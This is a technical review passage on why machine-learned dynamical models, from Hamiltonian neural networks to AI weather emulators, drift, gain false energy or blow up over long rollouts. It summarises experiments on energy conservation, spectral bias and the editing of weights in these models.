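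Requiring stable long rollouts can even prevent a model from learning the true law. In one of Farenga and Manzoni's examples, the system's constant is λ = −20 + 2i and the time step is 0.2. With the correct constant, Euler's method would multiply the state's magnitude by about 3 at every step, although the real system decays quickly. A model that gives stable rollouts with this method and step must therefore have a different constant.

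Farenga and Manzoni extend part of the argument to nonlinear systems with a stable resting state. If the model's total squared error stays finite over an infinitely long Euler rollout from every starting point near that state, each eigenvalue μ of the learned Jacobian there must satisfy |1 + μh| ≤ 1, where h is the step length. This condition depends on the solver and its step length, regardless of the true dynamics. They conclude that the stability gained from long training rollouts is "merely a numerical effect".

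The proofs apply only to systems that come to rest, with fixed time steps and infinitely long rollouts. They do not cover the frictionless spring, predator-prey cycles or chaotic systems, whose motion never dies away. In a finite rollout, the loss still has its minimum at the constant that reproduces the data, which is −0.952 in the population example, though the loss becomes very flat around it. The correct constant of −1 would also give a stable rollout in that example, so stability does not distinguish the right law from a wrong one.

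A practical test is to run the trained model with a different solver or a shorter time step. Farenga and Manzoni report that models trained on rollouts or with teacher forcing depended on the solver and step length used in training. Models trained by their method, velocity matching, stayed accurate when these changed. Velocity matching draws straight lines between successive measurements, picks random points on them, and trains the model to match the slope of the line at each point.

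After the same number of training iterations, velocity matching had less than a tenth of the error of teacher forcing or rollout training, even though it never uses the model's own predictions as inputs and so should also suffer from exposure bias. Its forecasts also preserved invariants and reproduced chaotic attractors that the other methods missed. Training on correct data can therefore be enough for a good long forecast if the model learns the vector field accurately enough.

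## Why learned motion gains or loses energy

Almost any small error in a learned vector field turns the closed orbit of a frictionless spring or pendulum into a spiral. The predicted motion then gains or loses energy in every cycle, even though the real system's energy stays constant.

### Why closed orbits are fragile

Suppose a model has learned the following equations for the spring with unit mass and stiffness:

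dx/dt = v + 0.01x,  dv/dt = −x + 0.01v.

At every state, the error is only 1% of the true rate of change. The predicted period is exactly right, but the amplitude grows as e^(0.01t), or about 6.5% per period. By t = 200, after nearly 32 periods, the amplitude and top speed are 7.4 times their original values, and the energy is 55 times its original value. A mass released at rest from x = 1 can never move faster than 1, so a predicted speed of 7.4 is physically impossible. With a false growth rate of −0.01, the energy would instead fall to 2% of its original value over the same time.

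This is hard to detect from the training loss. With a training horizon of one period, the mean squared error is about 0.0014. Measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both position and velocity would add 0.02, about 14 times as much.

To see why most errors have this effect, add a small error (e₁, e₂) to the true vector field. The energy ½x² + ½v² then changes at the rate x·e₁ + v·e₂, and the orbit closes only if the gains and losses cancel exactly over a cycle. For small errors, Green's theorem gives the energy gained in one cycle as approximately

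the integral of (∂e₁/∂x + ∂e₂/∂v) over the area inside the orbit.

The expression in brackets is the divergence of the error, which measures whether nearby states spread apart or bunch together. In the example it is 0.02 everywhere and the orbit encloses an area of π, so the mass gains about 0.063 units of energy in the first cycle, or 13% of its initial energy. The structure of an ordinary network does not force this integral to be zero.

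Some errors leave the orbits closed. If the model learns a stiffness of 1.01 instead of 1, the circles become ellipses. A mass released from x = 1 then has up to 1% too much energy as it passes the centre, but the excess disappears by the end of each swing. The forecast gradually gets ahead of the true motion, but its speed never becomes absurd.

### Spirals in the predator-prey model

In the predator-prey model, H takes the place of energy, and a forecast that spirals does not conserve it. Yang and colleagues, whose neural ODE produced spirals and negative populations, compared it with four other models:

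- **Physics penalty:** the loss also includes the squared difference between the network's rates of change and those of the true equations, at states on both the predicted and the true trajectories.
- **More starting points:** each round of training uses 128 starting points instead of 32, many of them with very small populations. This version also splits each trajectory into four segments and penalises gaps between them.
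- **MPINeuralODE:** this combines the physics penalty with the additional starting points.
- **Four-parameter model:** this has the exact form of the Lotka-Volterra equations and learns only the four constants.

The table shows the mean squared error for typical starting populations and for a wider range of held-out ones. The last column shows how far H moves from its starting value on average, as a fraction of that value.

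| Model | Error, typical starts | Error, held-out starts | Drift in H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural ODE | 1.31 | 20.46 | 1.08 |
| Physics penalty | 2.68 | 16.56 | 0.940 |
| More starting points | 2.66 | 16.10 | 0.943 |
| MPINeuralODE | 3.31 | 15.63 | 0.926 |
| Four-parameter model | 0.00000013 | 0.0000032 | 0.0035 |

Yang and colleagues report these results as three measures: error from new starting points, error over a long forecast, and drift in H. The two error measures are identical for every model because both cover the same 30 time units. The training trajectories are also 30 units long, so the study tests new starting points but not forecasts beyond the training horizon.

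On held-out starts, the physics penalty reduced the error by 19%, the additional starting points by 21%, and the two together by 24%. In the plots, the penalty closed the orbits near the training data, but wider orbits still drifted. With more starting points, the orbits kept roughly the right shape but spiralled slightly. Even in MPINeuralODE, H was off by an average of 93% of its starting value. A few very bad forecasts could account for much of that average, but the result still poorly supports the paper's statement that the model recovers closed orbits.

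MPINeuralODE's physics penalty is a soft constraint that compares the network with the exact Lotka-Volterra equations, including their constants, although the paper calls the method data-driven and says that it needs "no knowledge of the governing equations". So only the plain neural ODE and the version with more starting points are purely data-driven. The version with more starting points achieved most of the improvement without the equations.

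The four-parameter model does better because of the form of its equations. It trained on the true rates of change at sampled states, which the physics penalty also supplies, yet its error on held-out starting states was millions of times smaller than MPINeuralODE's. For any positive constants, the Lotka-Volterra equations conserve a version of H with those constants, so a small error in the constants changes the shape and timing of the orbits but cannot make them spiral.

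### Networks that conserve a learned energy

A model can also rule out this kind of spiral without knowing the equations. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, trained a network to output a single energy-like number, Ĥ(q, p), where q is position and p is momentum. For the spring with unit mass, these are x and v. The slopes of Ĥ then give the motion through Hamilton's equations:

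dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q.

Training adjusts Ĥ until these rates of change match those in the data. By the chain rule, Ĥ itself changes along a predicted trajectory at the rate

(∂Ĥ/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂Ĥ/∂p)(dp/dt) = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0.

The network therefore conserves its learned energy whatever its weights are, apart from small numerical solver errors. The divergence of its vector field is also zero everywhere, so the integral that measured the energy gained per cycle is zero. Because its form guarantees a conservation law, the network is not purely data-driven, but it can be used to test whether the lack of such a law causes false growth and damping.

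Greydanus and colleagues compared Hamiltonian networks with ordinary networks that output the rates of change directly. The test loss below measures the error in the rates of change and, for the video, also in the reconstructed images. The energy error is the mean squared difference between the true and predicted energies in a rollout.

| System | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
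|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.00038 |
| Ideal pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.390 | 0.014 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.000039 |
| Video of a pendulum | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

The spring gives the clearest comparison, because the two networks had almost the same test loss but the ordinary network's energy error was about 450 times the Hamiltonian network's. For the ideal pendulum, it was only 1.7 times as large. In the two-body system, the Hamiltonian network also predicted the rates of change more accurately, so conservation may not explain all of its advantage. Both networks' orbits eventually diverged from the true ones, but the Hamiltonian network's energy stayed roughly constant while the ordinary network's grew without bound.

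A Hamiltonian network assumes that energy is conserved, so it can't represent the slight friction in the real pendulum. It fitted the pendulum's rates of change less well than the ordinary network did, and it kept the energy roughly constant while the real pendulum was losing some.

### Is conservation the reason they work?

Hamiltonian networks differ from ordinary ones in several ways, so their success doesn't show which difference matters. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tried to separate the effects of these differences in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*. They simulated pendulums with several links, some rigid and some springy, and ran each model for 20 times the length of its training trajectories.

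They first plotted the error in the true energy against the rollout error, which is the error in the predicted state. Hamiltonian networks usually had smaller errors in both, but their results fell on the same line as those of neural ODEs, so they conserved the true energy no better at a given rollout error. The energy errors of both types grew roughly in proportion to time.

The reason this is possible is that a Hamiltonian network conserves Ĥ, not the true energy H. Gruver and colleagues prove that for any model whose vector field has an error of at most δ, the true energy changes by less than

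T·δ·(the largest slope of H)

over a time T, provided the forecast stays in a region where these limits hold. In the spiralling spring, the energy grows exponentially because the error in the vector field grows with the amplitude.

A Hamiltonian network has a tighter limit under much the same conditions. Let D = Ĥ − H be the error in the learned energy. Since Ĥ is constant during a forecast, H changes by the same amount as D, with the opposite sign. The slope of D equals the error in the vector field in size, which is at most δ. The change in H between the starting state and the current one is therefore at most δ times the distance between them, provided the vector field error also stays within δ along the straight line joining them. On the spring's unit circle, that distance never exceeds 2. With δ = 0.01, the energy error is at most 0.02 for a forecast of any length, whereas the general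 limit reaches 2 by t = 200.

Gruver and colleagues point out that small errors in slope can add up to a large error in Ĥ. But this happens only over a large distance or in states where the slopes are less accurate. The steady growth they measured in Hamiltonian networks therefore suggests that the forecasts moved into states where the learned energy fitted less well.

If conserving energy makes a forecast more accurate, comparing models at equal rollout error cannot show that benefit, because it matches each Hamiltonian network with an equally accurate neural ODE. Their other experiments avoid this problem.

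One of these experiments trained neural ODEs with a penalty for vector fields that were not Hamiltonian, meaning that they could not come from any energy function. The penalty did not meaningfully improve long forecasts at any strength, and in some systems the models with more nearly Hamiltonian fields did worse. This is evidence against energy conservation as the main source of accuracy, but a penalty only makes a field nearly Hamiltonian, and even a small remaining divergence can make a closed orbit spiral.

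What helped most was second-order structure, in which acceleration changes velocity and velocity changes position:

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = A(x, v).

The network learns only the acceleration A, so the position it predicts always changes at the predicted velocity. Many Hamiltonian networks have this second-order structure because they split the energy into a kinetic part, p²/2m for a single mass m, and a potential part that depends only on position. When Gruver and colleagues removed the split, the Hamiltonian networks became much less accurate. Neural ODEs came close to the Hamiltonian networks' accuracy once they were given second-order structure.

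A gap remained for rigid pendulums described by angles. Their energy has a much simpler formula than their accelerations, so it may be easier for a network to learn. For springy pendulums described by x and y coordinates, where the two formulas are about equally complex, the gap disappeared or reversed.

Second-order structure also helped where energy is not constant. On pendulums with drag, the neural ODE nearly matched a Hamiltonian network with extra terms for energy loss. Gruver and colleagues also tested simulated robots that move under their own power and touch the ground. They trained on sequences of three states and tested on sequences of 200. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, and neural ODEs with second-order structure did best.

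These experiments weaken the claim that missing conservation explains why ordinary networks forecast less accurately. They don't show that second-order structure prevents false growth. The model

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = −x + 0.02v

has that structure, but its amplitude still grows as e^(0.01t), the same rate as in the earlier example. The false term acts like friction in reverse. Second-order structure can make such errors smaller by leaving less to learn, but only a further condition on A can rule them out.

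### Later tests of Hamiltonian networks

In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) found a case where conservation does seem to matter. They trained an ordinary network and a Hamiltonian one of almost the same size on 70 simulated pendulum trajectories, each 10 time units long. Neither network had second-order structure, and both used the same numerical solver. The table gives averages over five training runs, where drift is the largest change in the true energy.

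| Forecast length | Squared error, ordinary | Squared error, Hamiltonian | Energy drift, ordinary | Energy drift, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000028 | 0.0000023 | 0.00099 | 0.00022 |
| 50 | 0.00025 | 0.000055 | 0.0046 | 0.00022 |
| 100 | 0.0035 | 0.00022 | 0.0091 | 0.00022 |

At t = 10, the two networks had similar trajectory errors, but the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was less than a quarter of the ordinary network's. This differs from what Gruver and colleagues found, although the ordinary network's drift varied widely between runs. After t = 10, the ordinary network's drift kept growing while the Hamiltonian network's stayed level, as the tighter limit predicts. Apart from a constant offset, the learned energy was wrong by at most 0.0002 over the range of starting states. If it was at least as accurate elsewhere on the orbits, the Hamiltonian network's drift could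 never exceed 0.0004.

The ordinary network was still quite accurate. The pendulums had energies between 0.04 and 0.85, so after 16 periods the network's energy drift was only a few per cent of a typical energy. With plenty of noise-free data, false energy growth can be too slow to matter for a long time.

A harder test used a body orbiting under gravity in three dimensions, with training trajectories of 6 time units. At t = 10, the ordinary network's energy drift was 0.33. Circular orbits in the training range have true energies between −0.36 and −0.56, and a body escapes when its energy reaches zero, so the drift was nearly as large as the energy the most weakly bound of these orbits would need to escape. The Hamiltonian network's drift was only 0.042, but it had grown from 0.009 at t = 1, so it had not levelled off in this test.

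The advantage also depends on the amount of data. With only eight pendulum trajectories, the ordinary network predicted the rates of change about twice as accurately as the Hamiltonian one.

Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Frequency-Structured Hamiltonian Neural Network for Multi-Timescale Dynamics*, report less favourable results for standard Hamiltonian networks. They trained models on 10 steps and ran them for 1,000. On a single pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's squared error was 0.00093, compared with 0.00035 for an ordinary network. Its average error was also higher on a double pendulum and on a pair of coupled fast and slow oscillators, but lower on a chain of masses joined by nonlinear springs. A plain neural ODE had a lower error than the standard Hamiltonian network on all four systems. These are errors in the predicted state, so a model with a higher error could still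 have conserved energy better.

In a later paper, *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, the same researchers (Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette, 2026) note that Hamiltonian networks compute forces from the slope of the learned energy, so a small but rapid ripple in that energy can cause a large error in the force. For example, a ripple of 0.001·cos(100x) changes the energy by at most 0.001 but the force by up to 0.1.

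The new model splits the energy into kinetic and potential parts and computes each from functions of a few neighbouring masses. Removing the split raised the normalised error from 0.0049 to 0.038 on a chain of eight masses, and from 0.0067 to 0.071 on a chain with a different spring law. The error in how far the masses swung rose from about 0.8% to 1.6% on the first chain and 2.7% on the second. Every version conserved its own learned energy, so conservation can't explain these differences. The results support Gruver and colleagues' view that the kinetic-potential split matters, although the version without the split also used different inputs.

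The split also helped at unfamiliar energies. A standard Hamiltonian network trained on pendulums with energies up to 4 had a normalised error of 0.000027 within that range, but 1.3 at energies of 6 and 8. Predicting the average of the true motion would score about 1. The pendulum spins faster at higher energies, so the standard network has to extrapolate to larger momenta. The new model has the kinetic energy's p² dependence built in, and its error stayed below 0.0000001. The standard network still conserved its learned energy in this test, but that energy was no longer close to the true energy.

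### Forces between atoms

Simulations of atoms can distinguish the effect of energy conservation from that of second-order structure. In molecular dynamics, forces change the atoms' velocities and velocities change their positions, so second-order structure is always present. A neural network can either learn the potential energy and compute the forces from its slope, or predict the forces directly.

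Forces that don't come from a potential energy can do net work around a closed path. If a particle circles a centre at radius 1, held by an inward force of 1, and the model adds a false force of 0.01 in the direction of motion, the particle gains about 2π × 0.01, or 0.063, units of energy on the first lap and more on every later lap. This can't happen to a mass moving along a line under a force that depends only on its position, because such a force always comes from a potential energy.

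According to *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), deriving forces from a predicted energy takes two to three times as much computation as predicting them directly, and direct models sometimes have lower errors on standard tests, perhaps because they can fit forces and energies separately.

In long simulations, the ranking can reverse. *The dark side of the forces* (2024) compared the two types in simulations where total energy should stay constant. All the models that derived forces from an energy kept a stable temperature, while all those that predicted forces directly drifted noticeably. *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025) also found significant energy drift with direct forces, and therefore computed forces from the slope of a learned energy.

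This is stronger evidence that missing conservation causes energy drift, because second-order structure was present throughout and did not prevent the drift. But the models also differed in other ways, and missing conservation may not explain the most extreme failure. In a simulation of graphene, a direct-force model called ORB gained energy explosively, and *The dark side of the forces* suggests that graphene may have been outside ORB's training data.

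## Errors at small spatial scales in weather and fluid models

The atmosphere contains motions of very different sizes, from jet streams that circle the globe to fronts a few tens of kilometres wide. A model that predicts the large motions well can predict the small ones badly with almost no increase in its training loss. One explanation for failed long forecasts is that errors in the small motions grow during a rollout until they ruin the predictions of the large ones too.

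### Why squared error neglects fine detail

The temperature around a circle of latitude can be written as an average plus a sum of waves of the form A cos(kx − φ), where x is the longitude in radians. The wavenumber k is the number of complete waves that fit around the circle. At the equator, which is about 40,000 kilometres long, wavenumber 4 has a wavelength of 10,000 kilometres and wavenumber 100 has a wavelength of 400 kilometres. The amplitudes A at all wavenumbers form the field's spectrum, and in large-scale flows they fall steeply as k rises.

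Apart from any error in the average, the mean squared error is likewise half the sum of the squared amplitudes of the errors at each wavenumber. Suppose a field has a large wave of amplitude 1 and a small one of amplitude 0.001. A forecast that leaves out the small wave has a mean squared error of 0.0000005, the same as one that gets the large wave's amplitude wrong by 0.1%. *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models* (Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh, 2023) reports that in a simplified model of the jet stream, the squared amplitudes at the largest and smallest scales also differ by a factor of about a million.

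The network can add to this neglect. Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn smooth, large-scale structure before fine detail. Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate it with a network that has one input and one hidden layer of tanh units. During training, the error at wavenumber k changes the parameters at a rate roughly proportional to

D(k)·e^(−πk/2|w|),

where D(k) is the size of the remaining error and w is the weight that a unit applies to its input. With w = 1, the exponential factor is about 0.2 at k = 1 and 0.00000015 at k = 10. A weight of 10 would bring the factor at k = 10 back up to 0.2, but training has to produce that weight first.

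A network can also look biased toward large scales without learning small scales more slowly. Ainslie, Lai and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *The Dynamics of Spectral Bias in Operator Learning*, trained networks to solve a simple differential equation. In ordinary dense networks, the error left after training was about the same size at every wavenumber, but the true solution was weaker at higher wavenumbers. An error of 0.001 is negligible for a wave of amplitude 1 but as large as the whole signal for a wave of amplitude 0.001. The effect comes partly from the training data, because linear networks learned every scale when the inputs contained all scales equally, though nonlinear dense networks still had some error.

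Errors in fine detail would matter less if each scale evolved separately. In a fluid they interact, because the flow carries its own velocity along, and the equations therefore multiply the velocity by its own gradient. Multiplying two waves produces two others:

cos(30x)·cos(31x) = ½ cos(x) + ½ cos(61x).

Two short waves thus generate a wave as long as the whole domain, and an error in either of them changes it.

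### The claim of a universal cause

Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that spectral bias is the universal cause of instability in data-driven models of turbulent flow. They ran several published weather models far beyond their usual range. FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps blew up. Pangu-Weather with 6- or 24-hour steps and FourCastNet's successor did not, but their ten-year averages were wrong. Pangu-Weather, for example, produced a strong average east-west wind high above the equator, where the real average is close to zero. The models' spectra already differed from the real one after a single step.

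Chattopadhyay and colleagues found the same failure in a much simpler network, a small U-Net, which processes a field at several levels of detail. They trained one on coarse weather data and another on output from the jet-stream model. Both made accurate short forecasts but reached unphysical values after about 100 days. The distortion of map grids near the poles cannot explain the second network's failure, because the jet-stream model has no poles.

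This evidence shows that small-scale errors and failed forecasts occur together, but not whether one causes the other. Spectral bias alone also doesn't determine how a forecast will fail. Chattopadhyay and colleagues expect a blow-up if the large-scale flow becomes too strong and excessive smoothing if it becomes too weak. They concede that GraphCast's spectral error stayed constant, so its instability may have another cause.

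FouRKS, the method proposed to correct these errors, has three parts. The training loss penalizes differences between the predicted and true amplitudes at high wavenumbers. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta solver advances the state using a learned rate of change. Finally, every two days during the rollout, the method adjusts the network's last two layers so that the fine-scale spectrum of its predictions matches the average of the training data.

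With all three parts, the jet-stream model ran for 300,000 days, more than 800 years, with accurate averages and variability. A model trained on three weather variables at a resolution of 2° ran for ten years. But tests with only some of the parts suggest that spectral bias is not the only cause. With the penalty alone, the spectrum after one step was correct down to the smallest scales, yet the forecast error grew faster than without it. The solver alone slowed the growth of the error for about 30 days, but the forecast was unphysical by day 60. The solver and penalty together also failed by day 60.

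One likely reason is that the penalty compares only the amplitudes of features, averaged over latitude, and not their positions. Fine detail that has the right amplitude but is in the wrong place still incurs the double penalty described earlier. The third part kept the forecasts stable by repeatedly resetting the spectrum, which could suppress a build-up of small-scale energy whatever its cause.

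### A second test on chaotic waves

*PDE-Refiner* (Lippe, Veeling and colleagues, 2023) tested whether better small-scale predictions make rollouts last longer on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, the model of chaotic waves mentioned earlier. The main motion in this equation lies between wavenumbers 1 and 25. A U-Net trained on squared error was accurate only at the wavenumbers with large amplitudes.

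PDE-Refiner starts with an ordinary prediction and adds a little random noise to it. The network then estimates the noise, using the previous state, and subtracts it. Noise hides any feature weaker than itself, so the network has to reconstruct those features from the previous state. Each further round uses weaker noise, so the network focuses on weaker features.

The table shows how long forecasts stayed closely correlated with the true solution.

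| Method | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.4 |
| Four times as many parameters | 79.7 |
| Pushforward training | 75.4 |
| Loss with equal weight on all wavenumbers | 71.4 |
| Loss with extra weight on high wavenumbers | 66.9 |
| Correcting the average and removing wavenumbers above 60 | 74.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, one round | 89.8 |
| PDE-Refiner, three rounds | 97.5 |

Simply giving fine detail more weight made forecasts worse, because the network became less accurate at the dominant scales. PDE-Refiner had almost the same error as ordinary training at wavenumber 7, the strongest in the data, and much lower errors at the other wavenumbers.

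Tests at different resolutions gave more direct evidence. On a grid of 32 points, which cannot hold much fine detail, PDE-Refiner did no better than ordinary training. As the grid became finer, its forecasts stayed accurate for longer, while those of the ordinary model hardly changed. So PDE-Refiner was using information that the ordinary model did not use. Some of its gain came from wavenumbers 1 to 6, which are large in scale but low in amplitude in this system, so low amplitude may matter more than small size.

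These results measure accuracy, not whether the predicted states were physically possible. Errors in this equation grow at roughly 0.1 per second, so making the initial errors about nine times smaller should give an extra 22 seconds. The experiment therefore supports small-scale error as a cause of lost accuracy, but provides little evidence about blow-up. In a later test on the same equation, *On conditional diffusion models for PDE simulations* (2024) found that PDE-Refiner captured fine detail best at the start of the rollout but greatly overestimated it later.

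The choice of noise also matters. A standard diffusion model lasted only 75.2 seconds in tests by Lippe and colleagues. One reason for such results in turbulent flows, according to *Lazy Diffusion* (2025), is that standard noise wipes out fine detail almost immediately, so the network gets very little training on it.

Chattopadhyay, Hassanzadeh and two other researchers later separated small-scale error from its amplification in *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026), which compared 29 networks on the chaotic waves. Two networks predicted the next state directly and soon gave unphysical forecasts. Their Jacobians amplified small errors at rates of 48 and 60 per time unit, whereas the true system's rate is of order 0.1. The other 27 networks predicted a rate of change and integrated it. Their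 amplification rates were at most 0.34, and their errors grew slowly.

Spectral bias even helped keep those 27 networks stable. With the study's usual time step, the simplest solver would magnify the finest waves on the grid about a thousandfold per step if it used the exact equation. The networks avoided this because they had learned rates of change that were too smooth at fine scales.

### Eight weather models run for two years

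Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, ran eight published models for 2,920 steps of six hours. All had trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a conventional weather model. The rollouts began on 1 January 2024, or a year earlier for FuXi. The researchers looked for three types of failure:

- In a blow-up, the highest or lowest value on the globe grows exponentially over a 30-day window and leaves the historical range.
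- A model loses seasonality when its departures from the normal climate become too large compared with real departures. The limit is the largest ratio that results from shifting the real record by 30 days.
- A model has excess fine detail when the average amplitude at wavelengths below 400 kilometres stays above its 1990–2019 maximum for more than 30 days.

The table gives the day of each failure, first for air temperature 2 metres above the ground and then, after the slash, for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level (about 5.5 kilometres up). A dash means no failure in 730 days, and 0 means the excess was present from the first day.

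| Model | Blow-up | Loss of seasonality | Excess fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| SFNO | – / – | – / – | – / 142 |
| DLESyM | – / – | – / – | – / 14 |
| Pangu-Weather | – / – | 126 / 137 | – / – |
| AIFS | 268 / 21 | 516 / 588 | 226 / 15 |
| GraphCast | 370 / 326 | 156 / 165 | 37 / 10 |
| FourCastNet | 10 / 12 | 15 / 18 | 11 / 0 |
| FuXi | 5 / 158 | 109 / 147 | 12 / 5 |

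Across the nine variables tested, GraphCast blew up after 315 to 453 days and FourCastNet after 10 to 12 days. Aurora, SFNO, Pangu-Weather and DLESyM did not blow up in any variable. AIFS failed first near the poles, where its pressure-level heights became impossible while other regions still looked normal.

Most of these results held for other starting dates. Over ten dates, GraphCast's average blow-up time was between 233 and 347 days, depending on the variable. SFNO was less reliable than the table suggests, because some of its runs blew up, mainly in temperature at 100 hPa, high in the atmosphere. Aurora never blew up, but it lost the seasonal cycle of temperature and humidity at that level.

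The type of network doesn't explain the differences in stability. Aurora, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all use the same kind of transformer, but only FuXi became unstable. It was also the largest model, with 4.7 billion parameters, while DLESyM stayed stable with 3.5 million.

In GraphCast and AIFS, the excess energy appeared first at small scales and then spread to wavelengths of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, as the spectral explanation predicts. But in DLESyM and SFNO, the excess fine detail in the 500 hPa height stayed at small scales. FuXi's surface temperature blew up a week before its fine detail became excessive. In a probabilistic version of AIFS, surface temperature blew up after about 26 days with no excess detected. However, the measure of excess energy averages over the globe, so it can miss local errors, and it missed artefacts that were clearly visible in GraphCast's winds on day 250.

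### Noise, blurring and the date

Lehmann and colleagues then added random noise to the starting fields, matching its strength to each variable's normal variation. Aurora and SFNO removed the noise and returned to realistic weather. GraphCast's forecast diverged exponentially from its noise-free forecast, and the noise also badly disrupted AIFS. Pangu-Weather removed much of the noise but settled on unrealistic fields.

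Aurora recovered even when the researchers replaced its weather data with a picture of a cat. Within about 50 steps, it was producing realistic weather for the time of year. Different random starts led to different weather, and no predicted state was unusually close to any single day in the record, so the model wasn't replaying its training data.

A rollout needs to remove noise to keep its errors from carrying it out of the visited region. The models do this by filtering out fine detail and then rebuilding a plausible field. But removing noise once doesn't guarantee stability. With noise ten times as strong, SFNO's forecasts diverged from its noise-free forecasts. AIFS's forecasts settled at a constant distance from its noise-free ones, yet AIFS blows up in ordinary rollouts.

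A model that weakens fine detail at every step may remain stable, but it eventually predicts an atmosphere smoother than any real one. *Tadpole* (2026) points out that squared error hides this blurring because large features dominate the score. Pangu-Weather never had excess fine detail, yet it ended in a state that hardly changed with time.

Pangu-Weather probably lost its seasonal cycle because it doesn't receive the date as input. When Lehmann and colleagues trained a small version of Aurora without the date, it remained stable but had no seasonal cycle. They also started the full Aurora and AIFS from January weather labelled as June, and both models switched to the June seasonal cycle within days. Holding the date fixed removed the seasons.

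These models adjust the weather to fit the date, so a correct seasonal cycle is weak evidence that they have learned how the seasons develop. In the real atmosphere, sunlight drives the seasons, and land and oceans take weeks or months to warm up.

Even the most stable models predicted unrealistic numbers of extreme days. Such forecasts can stay within the historical range and still have an impossible climate. Lehmann and colleagues counted days from 2021 to 2024 that were unusually hot or cold for the time of year. Central Europe had 273 hot days in the ERA5 record but only 115 in Aurora's rollout. The Amazon had 124 cold days in the record, while SFNO predicted cold on 1,177 of the 1,461 days and DLESyM on none.

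### Retraining the models

To find out which features keep a model stable, the same researchers trained small versions of Aurora and SFNO from scratch, changing one feature at a time, and ran them for four simulated years. Both models have skip connections, which carry information past some of the network's layers. Removing them raised the validation loss by only 11% in Aurora and 5% in SFNO, but the predicted surface temperature lost its seasonality after 8 days in Aurora and 78 days in SFNO.

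Training Aurora to predict the change over six hours instead of the next state made its surface temperature blow up after 72 days, but the same training made SFNO more accurate in both short forecasts and the seasonal cycle. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that SFNO does better with this training because one of its skip connections runs directly from input to output. GraphCast and AIFS also predict changes, which may help explain why they blow up, but nobody retrained them to check.

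The Aurora result seems to conflict with the chaotic-wave experiments, where predicting a rate of change made forecasts more stable. The difference may arise because a model that adds a predicted change to its input also copies every error in that input. To remove an error, it must predict a change that cancels it, whereas a model that outputs the whole state can leave the error out. Copying errors does little harm if they hardly grow from one step to the next, as in the chaotic-wave models with very short steps. It is riskier when the model must repeatedly remove noise from a field.

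Aurora stayed stable under many other changes, including different attention windows, another normalisation method and only 3 atmospheric levels instead of 13. It was also stable without maps of land, soil and mountains, although corrupting those maps in a model trained with them ruined its forecasts. Cutting Aurora's parameters from 113 million to 21 million destroyed the realistic seasonal cycle.

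Two experiments are directly relevant to spectral bias. Researchers had attributed SFNO's stability to its removal of high wavenumbers inside the network. Lehmann and colleagues doubled the resolution of SFNO's internal grid in each direction, and the model still did not blow up. They also trained four versions of Aurora, combining resolutions of 0.25° and 1.5° with time steps of 6 and 24 hours. The fine-resolution models built up too much small-scale energy and the coarse ones were too smooth, but all four remained stable for four years.

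These results rule out spectral bias as a universal cause of blow-up, because the fine-resolution Aurora models had the small-scale errors but did not blow up. The direct and integrated models of chaotic waves also show that stability depends on how strongly a model amplifies errors. But in some models, including GraphCast and AIFS, excess energy at small scales spreads to larger scales before the larger flow collapses. The cause of that excess is still unclear.

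Errors may also grow because the model lacks information about the past. A coarse grid leaves out small motions that affect the flow, so the state on the grid may not fully determine what happens next. *Memory-Conditioned Flow-Matching for Stable Autoregressive PDE Rollouts* (Armegioiu, 2026) added a memory of earlier states to a generative fluid model. On one dataset, this reduced the error by 1.9% over 10 steps and 43.3% over 20. The gains were mainly at large and medium scales, with mixed effects on fine detail, so better small-scale predictions don't seem to explain them.

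### Editing a trained model's weights

Changing a few weights in a finished model is a more targeted test than retraining it. In *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators*, Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) did this with a version of NeuralGCM, a hybrid model that solves the equations of large-scale flow and uses a neural network for smaller processes. In their first runs, the model broke down after about four months as winds near the top of the atmosphere rapidly converged and spread apart. The network amplified these disturbances.

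Halving six columns of weights, which control the network's wind updates on the three highest levels, kept the model stable for a year. Three random changes of the same size to the same columns each made it unstable within 110 days. Setting the six columns to zero also failed, because the winds became too strong. With an added correction that kept average surface pressure steady, all six edited runs stayed within broad climate limits for 20 years, while none of the six unedited runs did so for more than four years.

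Weakening a few of NeuralGCM's outputs fixed the breakdown without adding any missing fine detail to the model. This is good evidence that excessive amplification in those outputs caused the breakdown. But NeuralGCM is not purely data-driven, and some runs with the weakened outputs still developed an unrealistically cold polar region.

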